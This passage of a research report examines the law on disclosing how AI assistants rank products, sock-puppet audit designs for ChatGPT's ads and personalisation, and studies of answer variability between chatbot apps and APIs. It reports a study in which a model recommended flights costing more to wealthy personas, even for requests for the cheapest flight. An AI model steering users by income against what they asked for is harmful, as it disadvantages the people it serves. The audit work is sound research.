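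It is also unclear how far the exemption in Article 7(4a) goes. It applies to "providers of online search engines", so on a literal reading OpenAI could claim it for everything ChatGPT does. A narrower reading would limit it to web search, the only part for which another law already requires a public description. ChatGPT's product cards would then need an explanation that shoppers can reach directly from the cards. The narrower reading fits the exemption's purpose better, but the wording supports the broader one.

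Article 27 of the DSA might also apply to part of ChatGPT. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT has features of a platform because it offers custom GPTs, which are versions of the assistant that users can set up and share. The business profiles that OpenAI introduced in November 2026 could support a similar argument, since firms supply the content and ChatGPT shows it to the public. The table gives the most likely legal position for each kind of answer.

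| Duty | Answer after a web search | Product cards from merchants' data | Answer from the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5: publish the main parameters | Yes | Probably, for merchants with a contract | Probably not |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 7(4a): explain the ranking to consumers | No | Unclear | Probably not |
| Same directive, point 11a: disclose paid ranking | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
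| DSA, Article 27: publish the main parameters | No | Only if this part is an online platform | No |
| DSA, Article 38: offer an option without profiling | Yes, from January 2027 | Probably | Unclear |

A single answer can fall into all three columns. The marketer's analysis of ChatGPT's metadata suggested that the model may come up with a laptop's name itself, take the price from a product database and add reviews from the web. The Article 5 duty would then cover the choice of reviews but perhaps not the choice of laptop, which matters most to the buyer. The user cannot easily tell where each part came from.

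Point 11a may not cover answers that ChatGPT gives without searching, because they may not count as "search results". However, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive also has general rules against misleading consumers and hiding commercial intent, which do not depend on whether ChatGPT has searched. Authorities could use those rules if a laptop maker secretly paid OpenAI to train the model in its favour.

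### Proposed changes to EU law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. It argued that newer laws, including the DSA, had made much of the regulation unnecessary. The proposal would keep some definitions and other provisions for a transitional period because other laws refer to them. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the proposal before it can become law.

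For marketplaces, the repeal would remove a duty that partly overlaps with Article 27. Search engines would no longer have to publish their main parameters, because Article 5 would be gone, Article 27 would still not apply to them, and Article 7(4a) would still exempt them unless lawmakers amended it. A German laptop shop, for example, could no longer demand to know what decides its place in ChatGPT's search results, though OpenAI would still have to disclose paid rankings and avoid misleading statements.

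The planned Digital Fairness Act could close this gap. The European Commission is reviewing EU consumer laws, including the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, and its work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026. Its 2025 consultation focused on manipulative interface design, addictive features, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation, not ranking criteria. However, if the act amended the directive, a single sentence could remove the exemption for search engines.

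The Digital Markets Act could also apply. It regulates the most powerful digital companies, known as gatekeepers. Vermeulen and Lemoine think OpenAI could become one, since the act covers search engines, but note that the test is harder to meet than the DSA's. A gatekeeper must rank under transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions and may not favour its own products. These duties concern the ranking itself and would help a laptop shop more than a description of the main parameters would.

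### The United Kingdom, the United States and China

In January 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed requiring Google to show the CMA and users that it ranks search results fairly, including in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google would also have to give businesses an effective way to complain. The CMA can set rules for Google's conduct because it gave the company "strategic market status" in general search in October 2025. The proposal would put the burden of proof on Google, which holds the evidence. It does not cover ChatGPT or the Gemini app. UK consumer law, which applies more widely, bans misleading commercial practices. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to fine companies that break it up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first.

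No general federal law in the United States requires companies to publish their ranking criteria. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) instead relies on the FTC Act, which bans deceptive business practices. In 2002 and 2013, FTC staff told search companies that they should clearly distinguish paid results from other results.

In 2020 the FTC settled a case against LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. LendEDU had said its rankings were objective and unaffected by payment, but the FTC alleged that it sold higher positions to the companies it ranked. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000, and the settlement barred it from making similar false claims. The case relied on LendEDU's own statements, so it would have been harder to bring against a site that said nothing about its ranking.

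China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, cover systems that generate content as well as those that rank, filter or personalise it, so the authorities don't have to decide whether an assistant is a search engine. Companies must tell users that they use such an algorithm, publish its basic principles, purpose and main operating mechanism, and let users switch off recommendations based on their personal characteristics. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also file details of their algorithms with the authorities, so the authorities may learn more than the public does. The fines for failing to inform users are small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but the authorities can also order a service to stop updating its content.

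### How useful the disclosures are

The best evidence on existing disclosures comes from the Commission's review of the consumer rules, for which researchers checked 85 shopping and travel websites and apps in ten EU countries. Only 30 (35%) disclosed which parameters influenced the default ranking. The explanations were generally clear but gave only general principles, for instance that the ranking depended on popularity or on payments from partners. An earlier study found ranking information in about a third of platforms' terms and conditions for sellers.

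Statements of this kind are as hard to test as OpenAI's "quality", since "popularity" could mean sales, clicks or reviews. The requirement to disclose "relative importance" should in principle lead companies to make claims about weights, such as that price matters more than delivery time. In practice, they can name two or three factors and say no more.

The laws also limit what an audit can conclude. They require companies to disclose only the main parameters, which the preamble to the Platform-to-Business Regulation describes as a limited set out of a possibly much larger number. The disclosed list therefore does not rule out other factors, and neither does OpenAI's phrase "factors like". Payment might slightly affect the order of shops without being a main parameter, in which case Article 5 would not require the company to mention it. Point 11a partly makes up for this because it covers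 any payment made specifically for a higher ranking, however small the effect.

An assistant's criteria are also harder to disclose because the weight of a factor such as price can change with the request. A shopper with a budget of 1,000 euros would learn little from a single description of the default weights. To be testable, the description would have to give the weights for some typical requests, such as requests for a laptop with and without a budget. Article 7(4a) doesn't require this even of the services it covers.

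In a survey of 10,000 people cited in the Commission's report, 21% said information about ranking parameters was often or mostly not easy to find, and another 27% said this was sometimes so. In a separate survey in the report, 52% said they at least sometimes could not understand the ranking method, compared with 54% two years earlier. This small improvement is weak evidence of the new rules' effect, because they had only just begun to apply and many countries introduced them late. These questions also don't measure how many people read the information once they find it. Someone who asks ChatGPT to recommend a laptop in order to save time seems unlikely to open a help page about how merchants are ranked.

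Labels on ads reach more people because they appear next to the result, but many consumers still suspect that some ads are hidden. In the same survey, 75% said they noticed hidden ads in search results at least sometimes, down from 78%. These figures are self-reported, and some respondents may have mistaken ordinary results for ads.

A disclosure can be useful even if few shoppers read it, because shops that fall in the rankings, consumer groups and auditors have good reason to read it closely. Even a vague public statement creates liability if it is false. The European Commission lists giving consumers untruthful information as an example of an unfair business practice. A company that says payment plays no part in its recommendations is making a factual claim, whether or not a law required it to say anything.

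Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, courts and authorities can also require a company to provide evidence that its factual claims are accurate. For example, an outside auditor might find that ChatGPT names laptop makers more often after they start to advertise, but be unable to rule out other causes. The finding would not prove that OpenAI had broken its promise, but an authority could use it as a reason to ask the company for proof.

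This liability depends on how much a company has said. OpenAI's promise that advertisers cannot alter responses is specific enough that it could be false, while "objectively useful" is closer to ordinary sales talk. If companies are liable only for what they choose to say, cautious lawyers will advise them to say less. A duty to publish the main ranking parameters and their relative importance works against this, provided that someone enforces it and rejects lists of vague terms.

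## Sock-puppet audits with simulated users

Researchers can test whether ChatGPT treats people differently by creating accounts for fictitious people, sending the same requests from each account and comparing the answers. Christian Sandvig and colleagues included this method, the sock-puppet audit, in a 2014 typology of five ways to audit online platforms for discrimination. They drew on older field experiments, such as those in which testers of different races ask about the same flat.

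### How the method works

The auditor starts with a claim to test. For example, if a user asks for the cheapest laptop with 16 GB of memory, price should decide the answer and the user's income should make no difference. The News International's *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (2026) describes a similar test with flights. Researchers from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University gave fictional user profiles to 13 models in 325,000 experiments. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, recommended flights to wealthy users that cost $198 more on average than those it recommended to low-income users. According to the article, this can happen even if the user asks for the cheapest flight.

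The next step is to create accounts that differ in one attribute. To test the effect of income, for example, the auditor needs a proxy, because an assistant can't see a user's income directly. Custom instructions could describe the user as a surgeon on half of the accounts and as a warehouse worker on the other half. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of ads on TikTok, used the price of the user's device as its proxy. Proxies nearly always carry other information too. A surgeon might want a laptop with a good screen for viewing scans, so the auditor should try several occupations before attributing a difference in recommendations to income.

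The accounts then have to send the same words from the same country, with the same settings. They also have to send them at the same time, because a laptop's price may change between morning and evening. The accounts should use the website or app, since the audit is about what ordinary users see.

The auditor records everything on the screen, including the text, the product cards and their order, the prices, the sources, any ads, and the name of the model if the interface shows it. Screenshots are worth keeping because a company may later change its criteria or dispute what an answer looked like.

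The final step is to compare the groups, which requires measuring how much the answers differ by chance. The TikTok researchers created two accounts for each setting, with the same name, age and behaviour. *Ads for Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study of Google that also used an identical control account and found personalisation in 11.7% of results. If two identical surgeon accounts get different laptops in a third of cases, the same rate of disagreement between surgeons and warehouse workers is not evidence of different treatment.

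### What the comparison measures

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, give a precise definition of the estimand, the quantity that an audit tries to estimate. Let Y be the outcome, such as the price of the recommended laptop, s the attributes that the platform can see or infer, and b the user's behaviour. The estimand is the difference in the expected outcome when the same behaviour comes with different visible attributes:

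Δ(s₁, s₀; b) = E[Y | s₁, b] − E[Y | s₀, b]

E stands for the average over many repetitions. Suppose all the accounts make identical requests, and the assistant recommends laptops costing an average of 940 euros to the surgeon accounts and 905 euros to the warehouse accounts. Then Δ is 35 euros.

Morosini and colleagues argue that earlier audits usually measured something else, because behaviour changed together with the attributes:

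E[Y | s₁, b₁] − E[Y | s₀, b₀]

Studies of real users can confuse the effect of occupation with the effect of the requests, since surgeons and warehouse workers write different requests. Puppet studies have the same problem if the auditor scripts a "rich" account to ask for premium laptops and a "poor" one to ask for bargains. The recommended laptops might then differ in price by 300 euros, mostly because of the requests. That figure could still be useful as a description of what the two kinds of shopper would see, but it would not show that the assistant had treated them differently because of their occupation.

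### Why average effects can mislead

Morosini and colleagues applied their definition to the social network X in November 2024, in the weeks after the US presidential election. They created 1,120 accounts and had OpenAI's GPT-4o operate them. Each account had one of 14 personas, which combined a political outlook with an age, gender, place, race and level of education. The model read each post and chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it. The persona instructions never changed, which kept the behaviour fixed.

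Each persona had 80 accounts. The researchers randomly assigned 20 to a baseline profile and 20 to each of three profiles that differed from it in age, gender or location. X could get the age from the birth date, and could infer the gender from the display name and the location from the IP address. A persona could therefore behave like the same young progressive in every account but be listed as 25 years old in one and 55 in another.

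The accounts recorded over 200,000 post views, split between X's algorithmic feed, "For You", and its chronological feed, "Following". For each type of content, such as toxic or political posts, the outcome was its share of posts in "For You" minus its share in "Following".

Averaged over all personas, the three attributes had little effect. The researchers estimated 18 effects, one for each combination of attribute and content type. Two were significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. Older age increased the extra toxic content by 0.8 percentage points, and a more urban location reduced the extra polarising content by 1.6 points. Neither result remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

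For all six types of content, however, a joint test rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect on any persona. Of 252 effects on individual personas, 26 were significant, about twice as many as chance would produce. The contrast with the average effects was clearest for left-leaning content, where none of the three averages was significant but seven effects on individual personas were. Some of these were positive and others negative, so they largely cancelled out in the average.

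These results are good evidence that X's response to age, gender and location depended on the persona, but weak evidence about any particular persona. Each comparison had only 20 accounts on each side, and Morosini and colleagues call this part of the analysis exploratory. Some of the variation could also be due to differences in the changes made to each persona, since some accounts appeared older than their baseline and others younger.

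An audit of laptop recommendations could miss unequal treatment in the same way if, for instance, stating an older age raised the average recommended price for people who ask about gaming and lowered it for people who ask about office work. To avoid this, the auditor should choose the groups before collecting data and create enough accounts for each.

### The audit of ads in ChatGPT

In August 2026 Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa published *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, a sock-puppet audit of ChatGPT's ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they created 91 accounts to represent users from different income and racial or ethnic groups, based on neighbourhood characteristics. The accounts used 335 prompts in more than 127,000 conversations. If every account used every prompt, each account sent each prompt about four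 times.

The researchers collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, or roughly three ads per 100 conversations. Lower-income accounts were more likely to receive ads. The odds ratio was 0.98 for every additional $1,000 of median household income, where the odds are the chance of seeing an ad divided by the chance of not seeing one. This effect compounds over larger income differences. If an account from a neighbourhood with a median income of $40,000 got ads in 4% of conversations, the ratio would imply about 1.5% for a $90,000 neighbourhood, because 0.98 to the power of 50 is about 0.36. The ratio is rounded, so a true value of 0.975 or 0.985 would give 1.2% or 1.9%.

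The pattern held across racial groups. The researchers found no significant link between race and ads, but cautioned that their sample was too small for firm conclusions. The number of conversations does not make up for this, because race and income varied only between the 91 accounts.

Communicate Online stresses that the study cannot explain the link with income. Advertisers may have targeted certain areas, the ad system may have valued certain users differently, or the accounts' conversations may have differed. If the conversations differed, the result mixes ChatGPT's response to income with its response to what the accounts wrote. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the link exists than that OpenAI's system uses income.

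Instead of simulating users, auditors of ad systems often buy two ads that should appeal to different groups, such as men and women, and measure who receives each. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), another audit of TikTok, points out that this method follows a particular ad and so does not suit questions about what a particular kind of user sees. It would also be difficult in ChatGPT, because OpenAI gives advertisers only totals such as views and clicks. Sock puppets, however, may miss ads aimed at specific people. Cox (2026), in *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, reported that advertisers can target people by their email address, phone number or phone identifier, and an invented person is unlikely to be on any advertiser's list.

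The audit by Lurie and colleagues measured who received ads, not whether the answers would have been different without them, so it does not test OpenAI's promise that ads don't influence answers. The researchers found that the ads were clearly separated from the text of the response, but this separation provides little evidence about what influenced the answer.

Data on how often assistants cite their advertisers can't settle the question either. SE Ranking, a search marketing company, analysed 50,006 commercial prompts and found that the advertiser was also a cited source in 3.63% of ad placements in ChatGPT and 11.53% in Google's AI Mode, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows*. ChatGPT's low figure is mildly reassuring, but nobody knows how often it would have cited those companies if they had not advertised. An assistant can also recommend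 a company without citing its website.

Answers can also influence which ads appear. OpenAI says ad selection can take into account the current chat, including ChatGPT's responses, so an answer that praises Lenovo laptops may lead the system to choose a Lenovo ad. If an auditor finds that answers above Lenovo ads mention Lenovo more often than other answers do, that does not show whether advertising affects recommendations.

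### Comparing accounts with and without ads

To test the promise, an auditor has to switch ads on and off independently of the answer's content. As of October 2026, free users could still turn ads off by accepting fewer messages and losing some tools, such as image generation and deep research. Users of Go, the cheapest paid plan, did not have this option. OpenAI states that turning ads off does not change how ChatGPT answers, so an auditor could test this claim by comparing matched free accounts with and without ads.

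Such a test could use 60 free accounts in the United States. OpenAI last described its rules in October, when it said that personalised ads were not initially available in the European Economic Area, so a test in Germany might cover only ads that match the current conversation. All the accounts would have the same stated age, location and settings. The auditor would randomly choose 30 to have ads in the first week and none in the second, while the other 30 did the reverse. This is possible because users can switch back at any time, as Meredith (2026) explains in *Tech Matters*. Comparing each account with itself removes the effect of any lasting differences between accounts.

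The auditor has to check that ads appear, because OpenAI shows none to users it predicts are under 18. The prediction uses the age of the account, the usual times of use and the topics of conversation, so a new account that asks about gaming laptops at all hours might look like a teenager's.

The simulated users should make requests that attract ads. Search Engine Land's *Study: ChatGPT ads appear on 26% of commercial prompts* reports that ads appeared on 25.94% of the commercial prompts in SE Ranking's data. A pilot could find laptop, mattress and insurance questions that regularly produce ads, and record which companies advertise on them. The pilot should include many companies, because one financial firm, BestMoney, accounted for 13.56% of the ads that SE Ranking found.

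Each conversation needs at least two requests, because the ad appears below the first answer and is most likely to affect later ones. After asking for a good laptop under $1,000, the simulated user could ask "Which of these would you buy?" If ChatGPT cannot see the ads, as OpenAI says, the second answer should favour the advertised brand no more often in accounts with ads than in accounts without them.

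*Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026), a theoretical study of advertising on AI platforms, describes three ways sponsorship could distort recommendations: selection, ranking and framing. The auditor should therefore record whether the answer mentions the advertiser, how early it does, and how warmly it describes the product. The people judging the wording should see the answers without the ads, so they don't know which group an answer came from.

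Many conversations in the group with ads will not contain one, and this dilutes the effect. Suppose that seeing an ad raises the chance that ChatGPT names the advertiser by 8 percentage points, and that ads appear in 26% of conversations. The average difference between the groups is then only about 2 points:

0.26 × 8 ≈ 2.1

A test with 2,000 answers in each group could easily miss a difference of that size. The auditor can divide the average difference by 0.26 to estimate the effect of an ad that appears, provided that switching ads off changes only the ads. Simply dropping the conversations without ads would be a mistake, because ads tend to appear in conversations where the advertiser was relevant anyway.

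The largest weakness of the design is that the ad-free version may differ in other ways. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* says that free users get the GPT-5.6 Luna model, but does not say whether ad-free accounts get the same one. In the theory of Ji and colleagues, a platform sets the quality and the amount of advertising of each plan together, so the plans may well differ in both. A weaker model might name famous brands more often, and famous brands are often advertisers.

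The accounts should send only text requests, stay well below the limits of the ad-free version and record the model name wherever ChatGPT shows it. The auditor could also include requests that OpenAI does not allow ads near, such as which blood pressure monitor to buy after a diagnosis. If the two groups got different recommendations for these as well, the ads could not be the reason, and the auditor should suspect the model or another feature of the plan.

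### Influence that reaches every account

A bias in the model's training, hidden instructions or product catalogue would reach accounts with and without ads alike, so even a large and careful test of this kind would miss it. Suppose that ChatGPT would name a certain laptop in 25% of answers without any commercial influence, and that such a bias adds 10 percentage points for advertisers. Let a be the extra effect of having ads in the account. The comparison then gives:

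(25 + 10 + a) − (25 + 10) = a

If a is zero, the laptop appears in 35% of answers for both groups, so the test finds no difference between them, even though advertising accounts for 10 of those 35 percentage points.

Morosini and colleagues use the same arithmetic for the opposite purpose. GPT-4o, which operated their accounts, may have had biases of its own, but subtracting one condition from another removes any bias that adds the same amount to every condition. This helped them because they wanted to measure the platform X, not GPT-4o. In a test of advertising, the bias that subtraction removes may be what the auditor is looking for.

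A null result would therefore support only the claim that turning ads on does not change the answers a user gets. To look for influence that reaches all users, the auditor would have to vary whether a company advertises, as in the trial with 40 laptop makers, rather than whether the user sees ads. This would still miss any bias that existed before the test.

### Wording and long conversations

A puppet on X could choose between only four actions, but a puppet on ChatGPT has to write its requests, and people can ask for a laptop in countless ways. Even with 335 prompts, the advertising audit's results may not hold for other prompts. Auditors can reduce this problem by drawing requests from records that real users have shared instead of inventing them.

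Wording also makes it harder to separate attributes from behaviour. X could guess a user's gender from a display name, but an assistant gets most of its information about users from what they write. A surgeon might mention a hospital, use technical terms or not mention price. Giving every account the same words removes most of these signals of who is asking, but if the words vary, the auditor can't tell whether the assistant responded to the person or to a different request. It makes sense to run two tests and report them separately, one with fixed wording and different account details, and another with fixed account details and wording typical of each group.

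Long conversations are also hard to script in advance, because ChatGPT may ask one account about its budget and immediately give another a list of five laptops. A puppet operated by a language model can reply sensibly to both, but its instructions must stay the same. The conversations will diverge, which the estimand allows for because it averages over everything after the starting point. However, the auditor can't easily tell which turn caused the difference. The puppet's model may also be biased towards certain brands and steer the conversation towards them. This would matter less when comparing two groups of puppets than when estimating how often real users see a brand.

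### Memory that puppets lack

Morosini and colleagues used only new accounts, and they warn that X may weigh profile details differently for established users. The problem is probably larger for ChatGPT, because a real user may have discussed work, money, children and old laptops with it for two years, and its memory of those chats can affect what it recommends. A puppet with an empty history shows only what ChatGPT recommends to new users.

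An auditor can give puppets a history by having them chat with ChatGPT for several weeks before the test, but this takes time and the result depends on what ChatGPT remembers. The Cisco and Carnegie Mellon researchers instead supplied the profile directly, which is quicker and gives the auditor full control. This method shows how a model uses a profile someone else wrote, but not which facts ChatGPT would have stored or recalled. Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that memory is more limited on the free plan, so results from free accounts may understate personalisation for paying users.

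Memory can also spoil a test while it is running. An account that asks about laptops on Monday and mattresses on Tuesday gradually builds up a mix of shopping interests, and the fiftieth answer it receives may depend on the previous 49. ChatGPT's Temporary Chat mode avoids this because it neither uses nor updates memory. However, OpenAI says that Temporary Chats show no ads, so they can't serve as the group with ads. If they were used only for the group without ads, the two groups would differ in both memory and advertising. The cleanest solution for an advertising test is to switch memory off in both groups, although auditors then learn nothing about users who leave it on.

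### Blocked accounts and legal risk

Companies try to detect automated accounts, for good reasons such as preventing spam. Morosini and colleagues spaced out their accounts' actions to resemble human browsing, gave each account an IP address that matched its stated location and created the accounts gradually. X still locked some of them until they had verified an email address. Losing accounts can distort a comparison if one group loses more than another, for instance if a platform flags accounts from certain places more often. The researchers found no evidence of this, but auditors always have to check for it.

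OpenAI offers free users unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, so a high volume of queries may still attract attention. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026), which collected answers from chatbot interfaces automatically, kept to 150 queries in three hours and paused for two hours whenever it hit a limit. At 150 queries every three hours, the 127,000 conversations of the advertising audit would take about 106 days, during which the model, the ads and the stated criteria could all change. Spreading the work over many accounts is faster but easier to mistake for an attack. A company that recognised the test accounts could also give them better answers than it gives other users.

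Puppets can also harm third parties. A click on an ad costs the advertiser money, and 1,000 clicks could cost up to $5,000 at the starting bids that OpenAI recommends. Puppets should therefore not click on ads, even though real users do and OpenAI may use those clicks to personalise later ads.

A platform's terms of service may forbid automated browsing even for research, as *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* notes, and this can stop other researchers from repeating an audit. Using invented names and birth dates may also break the terms. Morosini and colleagues, who consulted a law clinic, cite Sandvig v. Barr as allowing researchers to violate such terms. That reading is generous, because the case, brought by researchers including the Sandvig of the 2014 typology, concerned criminal liability under US computer crime law. The case would not prevent OpenAI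 from closing the accounts or suing for breach of contract, and an auditor in Germany could not rely on it.

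## How much answers vary between repeats, and between the app and the API

Sock-puppet audits have to allow for large chance differences between answers. SparkToro, an audience research company, and Gumshoe.ai, a start-up that tracks brands in AI answers, measured these differences by running prompts 2,961 times. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Recommendations Change With Nearly Every Query*, the chance that ChatGPT or Google's AI search would return the same list of brands twice was below 1 in 100. The same list in the same order came up less than once in 1,000 runs.

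### Why the same request gets different answers

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the system draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model calculates. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Dice Roll Method*, gives the formula for the probability of token v:

p(v) = exp(z_v / τ) / Σ_w exp(z_w / τ)

Here z_v is the model's score for v, the sum runs over all tokens w in the vocabulary, and τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how even the draw is. Suppose that after the words "I'd buy the", the token "Lenovo" has a score of 2, "Asus" has a score of 1 and all other tokens have a negligible chance. The model then continues with "Lenovo" in 73% of answers at a temperature of 1, and in 97% at a temperature of 0.3. The draw also affects the rest of the answer, because each token depends on the ones before it.

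At a temperature of zero, the system always takes the most likely token. Answers can still differ because servers process requests in changing batches, which slightly alters the arithmetic. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy at temperature zero had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

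Web search adds more variation because the results for the same query can change within hours. For example, a laptop review that appears in the morning may be gone by the evening.

Companies also change the system without telling users. For instance, they may send some accounts to an experimental version. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, by Jennifer Wang and colleagues at Stanford, tested for this by asking three ChatGPT accounts the same 200 questions, three times each. The accounts scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%, differences that could be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but the test covered only one set of questions and would not reveal an experiment that affected only shopping.

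Over longer periods, updates matter more. *Forecasting Brand Mentions in LLM Answers* (2026) cites research that found large changes between two dated versions of the same commercial model. Żatuchin warns that companies can also change safety filters or how they route requests without changing the version name.

Totals over many answers are much steadier than single answers. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), from Żatuchin's research group, ran 250 queries on models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity in February and September 2026. The brands' overall shares of recommendations correlated at 0.994 between the two dates, and the leading brand in each industry stayed the same. Random variation largely cancels out in such totals, so an assistant can have stable preferences even if its individual answers look erratic.

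### An audit of 117 product queries

The most detailed evidence on shopping advice comes from *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers used a language model to find likely requests for commercial advice in two public collections of real chatbot conversations, and human annotators confirmed 2,528 of them. From these, the researchers selected 117 broad requests for physical products, with a median length of eight words, and kept the original spelling. The people who wrote them were probably more interested in technology than the average shopper.

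The researchers sent every query three times under each of five conditions: the ChatGPT and Gemini websites, the API of each, and Google Search, where they recorded the AI Overview. The 1,755 requests produced 1,536 responses. Nearly all the missing responses were from Google Search, where 217 of 351 searches returned no usable AI Overview.

All requests came from the Netherlands. On the two chatbot websites, the researchers stayed logged out and opened a fresh browser profile each time, so differences between repeats could not come from memory or earlier chats. Repeats of a query were typically about two hours apart. The table shows the results for the three services that consumers see. The percentages in the middle three rows cover only responses that named a product or brand.

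| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product overlap between repeats (Jaccard) | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product "best" | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Overlap of displayed websites between repeats | 26.0% | 29.8% | 45.9% |

Jaccard overlap is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If each answer named five products, ChatGPT's overlap of 0.178 would mean that two of its answers shared one or two products, while two of Google's AI Overviews would share about three. ChatGPT's overlap with itself did not differ significantly from its overlap with AI Overviews, so asking ChatGPT again changed the products about as much as switching to AI Overviews did.

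Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that these figures are lower bounds, because their method counted "Apple iPhone 14" and "iPhone 14" as different products. For example, if two lists of four products share two, the overlap is 2/6, or 0.33, but it falls to 1/7, or 0.14, if the lists use different names for one of the shared products. Naming might also explain some of the difference between ChatGPT and AI Overviews, if ChatGPT varies its product names more.

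Studies using other measures have found higher overlaps. *Prominence-Stratified Failure Modes in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation* (2026) cites values between 0.50 and 0.61 for 30 repeats of a prompt within a day. In *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?*, the sets of brands that OpenAI's model named in February and September overlapped by 0.886. That comparison tracked a list of 50 brands, so an answer that switched from one Lenovo laptop to another would have counted as unchanged. An auditor checking whether a laptop maker gets favourable treatment can count brands, which vary less between answers than products do. To check how a particular laptop is treated, the auditor has to count product names and therefore needs more answers.

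The way answers presented products varied less between repeats than the choice of products. Whether a response named any product changed between repeats for only 11% to 13% of queries. First-person preferences appeared in some repeats but not others for 21% of queries in ChatGPT, 15% in Gemini and 5% in AI Overviews. The label "best" varied more, changing between repeats for 27% to 40% of queries. A laptop maker whose product is called the best in one answer therefore can't assume that the next customer will see the same label.

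ChatGPT tends to say which laptop it would pick, while Gemini usually lists options and asks a question. This difference in first-person language is the audit's clearest finding, and it is far too large to be due to chance. None of the stated criteria for shopping covers it, although it could affect sales as much as the order of products does.

Each repeat also brought in new sources. On average, ChatGPT displayed 2.65 different websites per query after one request and 5.56 after three. For the same query, ChatGPT and Gemini shared only 5.4% of their displayed websites, and in more than three-quarters of the comparisons they shared none.

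### Differences between the app and the API

According to Search Engine Land, SparkToro's study left open whether API answers resemble those real users get. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues tested this by sending each query to the API a fraction of a second after the website had answered. ("App" below means any version that ordinary users see, including the website.) On average, the app and the API shared 12.0% of their displayed websites for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. They had no website in common in 60.9% of ChatGPT's pairs of answers and 43.4% of Gemini's.

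These figures are meaningful only when compared with the overlap between repeats. Two answers from ChatGPT's app shared 26.0% of their websites, and two from its API shared 37.9%, so variation between repeats alone does not explain the 12.0% overlap between the app and the API. Gemini shows the same pattern, with repeats sharing 29.8% of their websites in the app and 43.0% in the API.

The app and the API also displayed different kinds of website. ChatGPT's API more often displayed manufacturers' sites, such as those of Nvidia and Asus, while its app more often displayed technology magazines. YouTube was 44.4 percentage points more likely to appear in Gemini's API than in its app. An auditor who used only the API might report that ChatGPT relies heavily on laptop makers' own pages, when its users mostly see independent reviews.

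The researchers don't attribute these differences to the API because they could not confirm that the app and API models matched. They used GPT-5.6 Luna through OpenAI's API, but the logged-out ChatGPT website did not show which model it was running. It named the same model when asked, but a model's statement about itself is poor evidence. The audit compared the app's and the API's sources but not the products they recommended, so it doesn't show how often the API would have named a different laptop.

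In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 multiple-choice questions to ChatGPT's app and to the API version of the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant. They asked each question three times with web search and three times without it in both the app and the API, which gave 4,812 responses. The questions were about social bias and safety rather than recommendations, so the results are only a partial answer here. Three of the researchers also worked on the audit of ChatGPT's ads.

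On the bias questions without search, two API answers disagreed in 8.9% of cases, two app answers in 10%, and an app answer and an API answer in 13%. The app and the API disagreed with each other more than either disagreed with itself on both sets of questions, with and without search. But the rate was at most 1.3 times that within the less consistent of the two, so much of the disagreement was probably ordinary variation between repeats. The sources differed far more. The app and the API had only 4% of their cited pages in common, even when pooled over three repeats. This does not show that their recommendations differ as much, but a request for a laptop leaves much more room for disagreement than a multiple-choice question with only a few possible answers.

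Search made answers less consistent in most of these tests. With search on in the app, the share of bias questions where at least one of three answers conflicted with the others rose from 14.7% to 21.2%. For the safety questions, that share fell from 12.3% to 8.4%, so an auditor can't assume that search always reduces consistency.

### Trying to make the API behave like the app

The Stanford study ran nine standard tests on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, with five repeats of each question. Between March and May 2026, the models scored on average 3.4 percentage points higher in the API than in the app. Their results were also more consistent in the API, where two repeats of a question were either both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% in the app. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the average gap in accuracy between the API and the app was 5.0 points, slightly more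 than the typical difference of 4.5 points between two successive OpenAI models in the API.

Wang and colleagues then tried to close the gap with settings that developers can control. They first added hidden instructions that had circulated publicly and supposedly came from the apps. Agreement between repeats in the API fell from 97.2% to 95.4%, close to the app's 94.8%. The hidden instructions may therefore explain much of the app's extra variability.

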